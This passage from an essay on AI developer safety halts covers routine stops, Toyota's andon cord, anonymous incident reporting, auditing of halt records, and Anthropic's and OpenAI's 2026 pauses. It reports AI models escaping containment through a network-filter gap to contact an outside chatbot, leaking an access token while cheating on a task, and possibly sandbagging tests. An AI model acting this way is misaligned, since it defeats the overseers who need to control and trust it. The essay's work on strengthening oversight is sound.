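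Proposals made during a halt are also more likely to be bad. If half were bad, the average expected loss would rise to $140 million, and stopping half of the bad ones would save $70 million. That saving still would not justify leaving computers idle for a month, but it would justify a five-day review costing $20 million. Corvane could therefore wait 30 days before weakening a rule in ordinary times, and require an independent reviewer's agreement before applying a weaker rule to a model it has already halted. The calculation favours making changes early, as Karnofsky also advised.

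A company could get around this procedure by repealing the delay first and weakening the threshold the next day. The procedure should therefore also cover changes to itself, so that a repeal has to wait 30 days too. Even then, a board that controls the document could ignore it and accept the bad publicity. Corvane could make this harder by writing the waiting period into contracts with its customers or with the outside reviewer, who could then ask a court to enforce it. Its June customer would be unlikely to sue for a longer wait, so the reviewer is probably the better choice.

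## Making halts routine and auditing the record

Corvane has halted a frontier training run only once, so everyone who follows the company remembers the halt and knows who ordered it. If Corvane had stopped some part of its work every two weeks for the past two years, the March halt would have been one of about fifty, and few customers would have wondered what the head of safety had done wrong. Observers learn little about a head of safety from a decision that everyone in her position makes regularly. Publishing the expected rate of false alarms protects her for the same reason.

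Frequent halts also give staff practice. Staff who stopped a small job last month know which command to use, whom to tell and how to start again. If the command doesn't work, they find out while nothing dangerous is running.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota has run its factories this way for decades. A cord hangs within reach of each worker on the assembly line, although some plants now use buttons. A worker who notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls the cord. A light comes on, a tune plays and a team leader walks over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, usually within a minute. If they have solved the problem by then, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise that stretch of the line halts.

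The worker therefore doesn't have to decide whether the problem justifies stopping a factory. She asks for help, and the line stops only if nobody can clear the problem in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts has the same structure.

Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reported that each assembly worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. A press comparison from the 2000s reported about 2,000 pulls a week for the whole plant. The two sources must have counted different things, since hundreds of workers pulling a dozen times each would pass 2,000 in a single shift. The press comparison also reported about two pulls a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap of a thousand to one, and the usual explanation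 is that Ford's workers did not trust their managers to welcome a stop.

General Motors had an unusually good chance to learn the method when it reopened a closed factory in Fremont, California, in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota called NUMMI. John Shook, who worked on the venture for Toyota, describes in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) how the cord worked there even though most of the workers came from the old factory, which had been one of GM's worst. GM's attempts to copy NUMMI elsewhere went badly. A former GM manager told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that a senior executive had ordered staff to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The staff could copy the equipment but not the relations between workers and managers. Susan Helper and Rebecca Henderson similarly argue in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the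 Decline of General Motors* (2014) that practices like Toyota's rest on shared understandings that are hard to write down, such as what will happen to a worker who stops the line when nothing is wrong.

If Corvane gives every engineer a stop button but pays research managers for finishing runs on time, it should expect the button to be used as rarely as the cord at Dearborn, which was pulled twice a week. For engineers to use it more, managers would have to come quickly, help with the problem and thank the engineer even when nothing was wrong. A team leader can usually check within a minute whether a bolt is tight, but finding out whether a model has become dangerous takes longer, so the cord is a better guide to stopping single jobs and training environments than to halting the largest run.

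### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

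The Aviation Safety Reporting System has passed on such warnings since 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the report. The system has received more than two million reports.

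Reporters also get some protection from punishment. If a pilot breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still find that she broke it, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

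The number of reports is a poor measure of how often anything happens, as NASA warns. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who thinks a controller noticed her mistake has more reason to file than one who thinks nobody did. NASA doesn't verify most of the accounts, and once it has removed the names, nobody can ask the reporter another question.

In an AI version, a detailed report would often identify the company even without naming it, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. An outside body could make each company harder to pick out by collecting reports from several companies and publishing them together. An engineer who left a file of solutions on a test machine is probably more afraid of her employer than of a regulator, so a promise from the regulator would reassure her less than one from Corvane. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report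 catastrophic dangers, but a report about a stray file would rarely qualify.

Developers have begun to publish some incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models over the previous six months. Later that month the company disclosed more, including a model that had posted a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Other developers can check for the same problem. But these reports mainly cover what models did, and the company chooses which to publish. They are a weak substitute for reports from engineers whose concerns were dismissed.

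### A six-week delay and a fourteen-day wait

Anthropic's November 2026 measures include both an occasional halt and a routine one. The company postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security around its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the decision was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. That made the delay easier to announce, because nobody at the company had to admit a failure.

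As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait applies regardless of who is in charge or what the tests show, so it implies no criticism of anyone. It also gives the safety team time to find problems before the model helps build its successor. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he evidently considers a short wait after each model compatible with that view.

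The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep improving their methods in December and apply them to the model they start training in January.

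| Measure | Estimated median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

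These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longest wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The group also wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so it has some reason to emphasize how little a milder measure achieves. Still, it sees value in the shorter wait, both for the postponement and as a way to practise.

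The two-week wait ranks above the six-week halt because it recurs with every frontier model and restricts the use of AI to speed up research. A developer that wants to slow dangerous progress may therefore do more by following a routine rule every time than by announcing a single, longer halt.

### Thirty-five seconds

A routine halt is useful only if the stopping mechanism works. OpenAI's 35-second stop depends on a central system that tracks the models running across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the models also stop if that system fails. Each failure would cause an unneeded halt that didn't reflect on anyone's judgement, which might help staff get used to stopping.

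The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop. In the incident of 20 September 2026 that led OpenAI to halt its most advanced training, the research model found a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the shutdown had worked.

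A drill might have revealed the fault beforehand. OpenAI's August statement on its safeguards describes simulated attacks on its security boundaries but does not mention rehearsing the pause. An outsider would want to know how many times staff have practised stopping a job, whether they knew the drill was coming, how many attempts failed, and whether 35 seconds is the usual time or the slowest. A company that reported three failures in forty drills would be more believable than one that reported only how fast it can stop a job.

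Drills are cheap compared with the losses they might prevent. Stopping all of Corvane's training for an hour every week would cost about $8.7 million a year. If a possible disaster would cost $5.6 billion, the drills would pay for themselves by lowering its yearly chance by about 0.16 percentage points. Corvane could probably find most faults for a small fraction of the drills' cost by stopping one job at a time.

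### What an auditor can check

A single halt is hard to judge from outside, but a record of twenty halts may show a pattern that nobody at the company intended. To judge that record, an auditor would need to see test logs and talk to staff. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes similar auditing to enforce limits on AI research, by outsiders with the same access as a privileged employee. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could do some of this auditing.

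The easiest thing to measure is the time from warning to halt. For each warning, the auditor should note when a detector raised it, when a person read it, when somebody decided to halt the model and when its output ended. In OpenAI's September case, the person responded quickly and the delay came afterwards, so faster reading would not have helped. The slowest cases are more informative than the average. The clock should start from the detector's own record, because staff can make a slow response look quick by logging the warning late.

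Test results bunched just below a threshold are another sign of trouble. *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (Brodeur et al., 2016) reports a similar pattern in economics journals, where too few results narrowly missed the standard for statistical significance and too many narrowly met it. Suppose Corvane's logs contain twelve results between 18 and 21 break-ins, and eleven of them are 18 or 19, just below the threshold of 20. If each result in that range were equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, the chance of at least eleven falling below it would be about 0.3%. A single near miss, such as the estimate of 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of 2, is not evidence of bunching.

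Bunching can have an innocent cause, since Corvane may stop training a model at 19 because it takes the threshold seriously. But Corvane may also have trained the model to do badly on the test, a possibility the AI Futures Project raises. The Project suggests training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and having automated auditors search the company's research for attempts to lower scores this way. Corvane's auditor could start by asking whether anybody had discarded or repeated tests that scored 20 or more.

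She should also compare the date of every threshold change with the private test results available that week. Publication dates alone could mislead her, because a company may know that a model is approaching the limit months before it publishes the results. If Corvane loosens thresholds only when a model is close to the limit and tightens them only when none is, it can't plausibly attribute every change to what it has learned.

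Renewals are easier to check. The auditor can compare the reasons for each extension and look for a new test, repair or finding. If the third renewal repeats the first almost word for word, somebody may be prolonging the halt to avoid responsibility for ending it. Some useful tests take two months, but in that case the first renewal should have given the date the result was due.

A company should keep a separate record of dissent and what happened afterwards. If Corvane overruled ten objections to restarting and one turned out to be right, its managers were probably weighing the objections sensibly. If six turned out to be right, that would suggest the managers were ignoring good advice. An empty log is harder to interpret, because everyone may have agreed or people may have learned to keep quiet. The auditor can find out which only by talking to them privately. At Corvane, she should at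 least find the engineer's request for a third run of the test.

### No false alarms at all

If a company with a cautious trigger never says that one of its halts was unnecessary, an auditor has reason to be suspicious. Suppose that Corvane expects 80% of its halts to be false alarms. Each halt then has a 20% chance of being justified, and the chance that five in a row are all justified is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

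The calculation assumes that 80% is the right figure, that the halts are independent, and that the company investigated each one until it knew whether the danger was real. But the trigger may be more accurate than Corvane expected. If one real flaw in its network caused all five halts, they would count as a single piece of evidence, with a 20% chance of being justified. Or the company may have repaired a suspected danger and restarted without establishing whether it was real. Anthropic still hadn't established this for Claude Opus 4 nine months after taking precautions.

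The first of these assumptions makes a large difference.

| Halts with no false alarm declared | 80% expected to be false alarms | 60% expected | 40% expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The 0.03% figure is also not the chance that Corvane is honest. Suppose that before seeing the record, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that Corvane conceals every false alarm, a 30% chance that it is honest and the true false-alarm rate is only 40%, and a 60% chance that it is honest and the rate is 80%. After a record of five halts with no false alarms, Bayes' rule raises her probability of concealment to about 81%. Almost all of the remaining 19% is the chance that Corvane is honest and misjudged the rate. She has good reason to investigate, but she would be wrong to accuse the company on the arithmetic alone.

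A record of nothing but false alarms can be suspicious too. At the expected rate, five halts out of five would be false alarms about a third of the time, but twenty out of twenty would be false alarms only about 1% of the time. A company with twenty false alarms out of twenty may be dismissing real dangers so that it can restart.

Once Corvane knows about this check, the company could defeat it by declaring an occasional cheap halt a false alarm and insisting that the expensive ones were justified. The auditor should therefore choose a few halts at random and have somebody reinvestigate them from the original logs. If the company labelled a halt "undetermined", she should ask what evidence would settle the question and why nobody has collected it. Companies should be free to use that label, but if they apply it to every halt, the auditor will have nothing to compare with the expected rate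 of false alarms.

### When a halt costs nothing

A fair objection is that routine halts are an easy way to look careful. A developer could schedule them for weeks when the computers need maintenance anyway, or pause one kind of training and move the same machines to another. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic's delay might be "safety-washing". The reader suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a deception that blatant.

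Neither Anthropic's past conduct nor the estimate of two to three days settles the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has its decision forced by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. As for the estimate, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can therefore take away much of a company's lead while barely changing when somebody develops a dangerous model. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, so the fairest test is whether the model it starts training in January is better protected than it would have been in November.

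To show that a delay was real, a developer could give its training schedule to an outside evaluator every quarter. If Anthropic's evaluators had an October schedule that listed a pretraining run for November, they could confirm that the company had postponed it. They could also check how the company used the computers instead. If Corvane paused one run and moved 95% of the machines to another frontier model, it should say so in the notice.

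Drills need a different standard from halts, because they aren't meant to involve a sacrifice. Corvane should count its drills separately and report what they uncovered, so that its publicity doesn't present forty drills as forty acts of restraint. It should not set a target for the number of stops. If managers required every team to use the stop button four times a quarter, engineers would press it on quiet afternoons, and the total would look like Georgetown's even though the teams' habits were still like Dearborn's.

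Frequent drills can also dull people's attention, as frequent alerts do. Corvane can reduce this risk by keeping drills short and varying them. If it announced a stop for ten o'clock every Monday, the drill would still test the switch, but staff would soon learn nothing from it.
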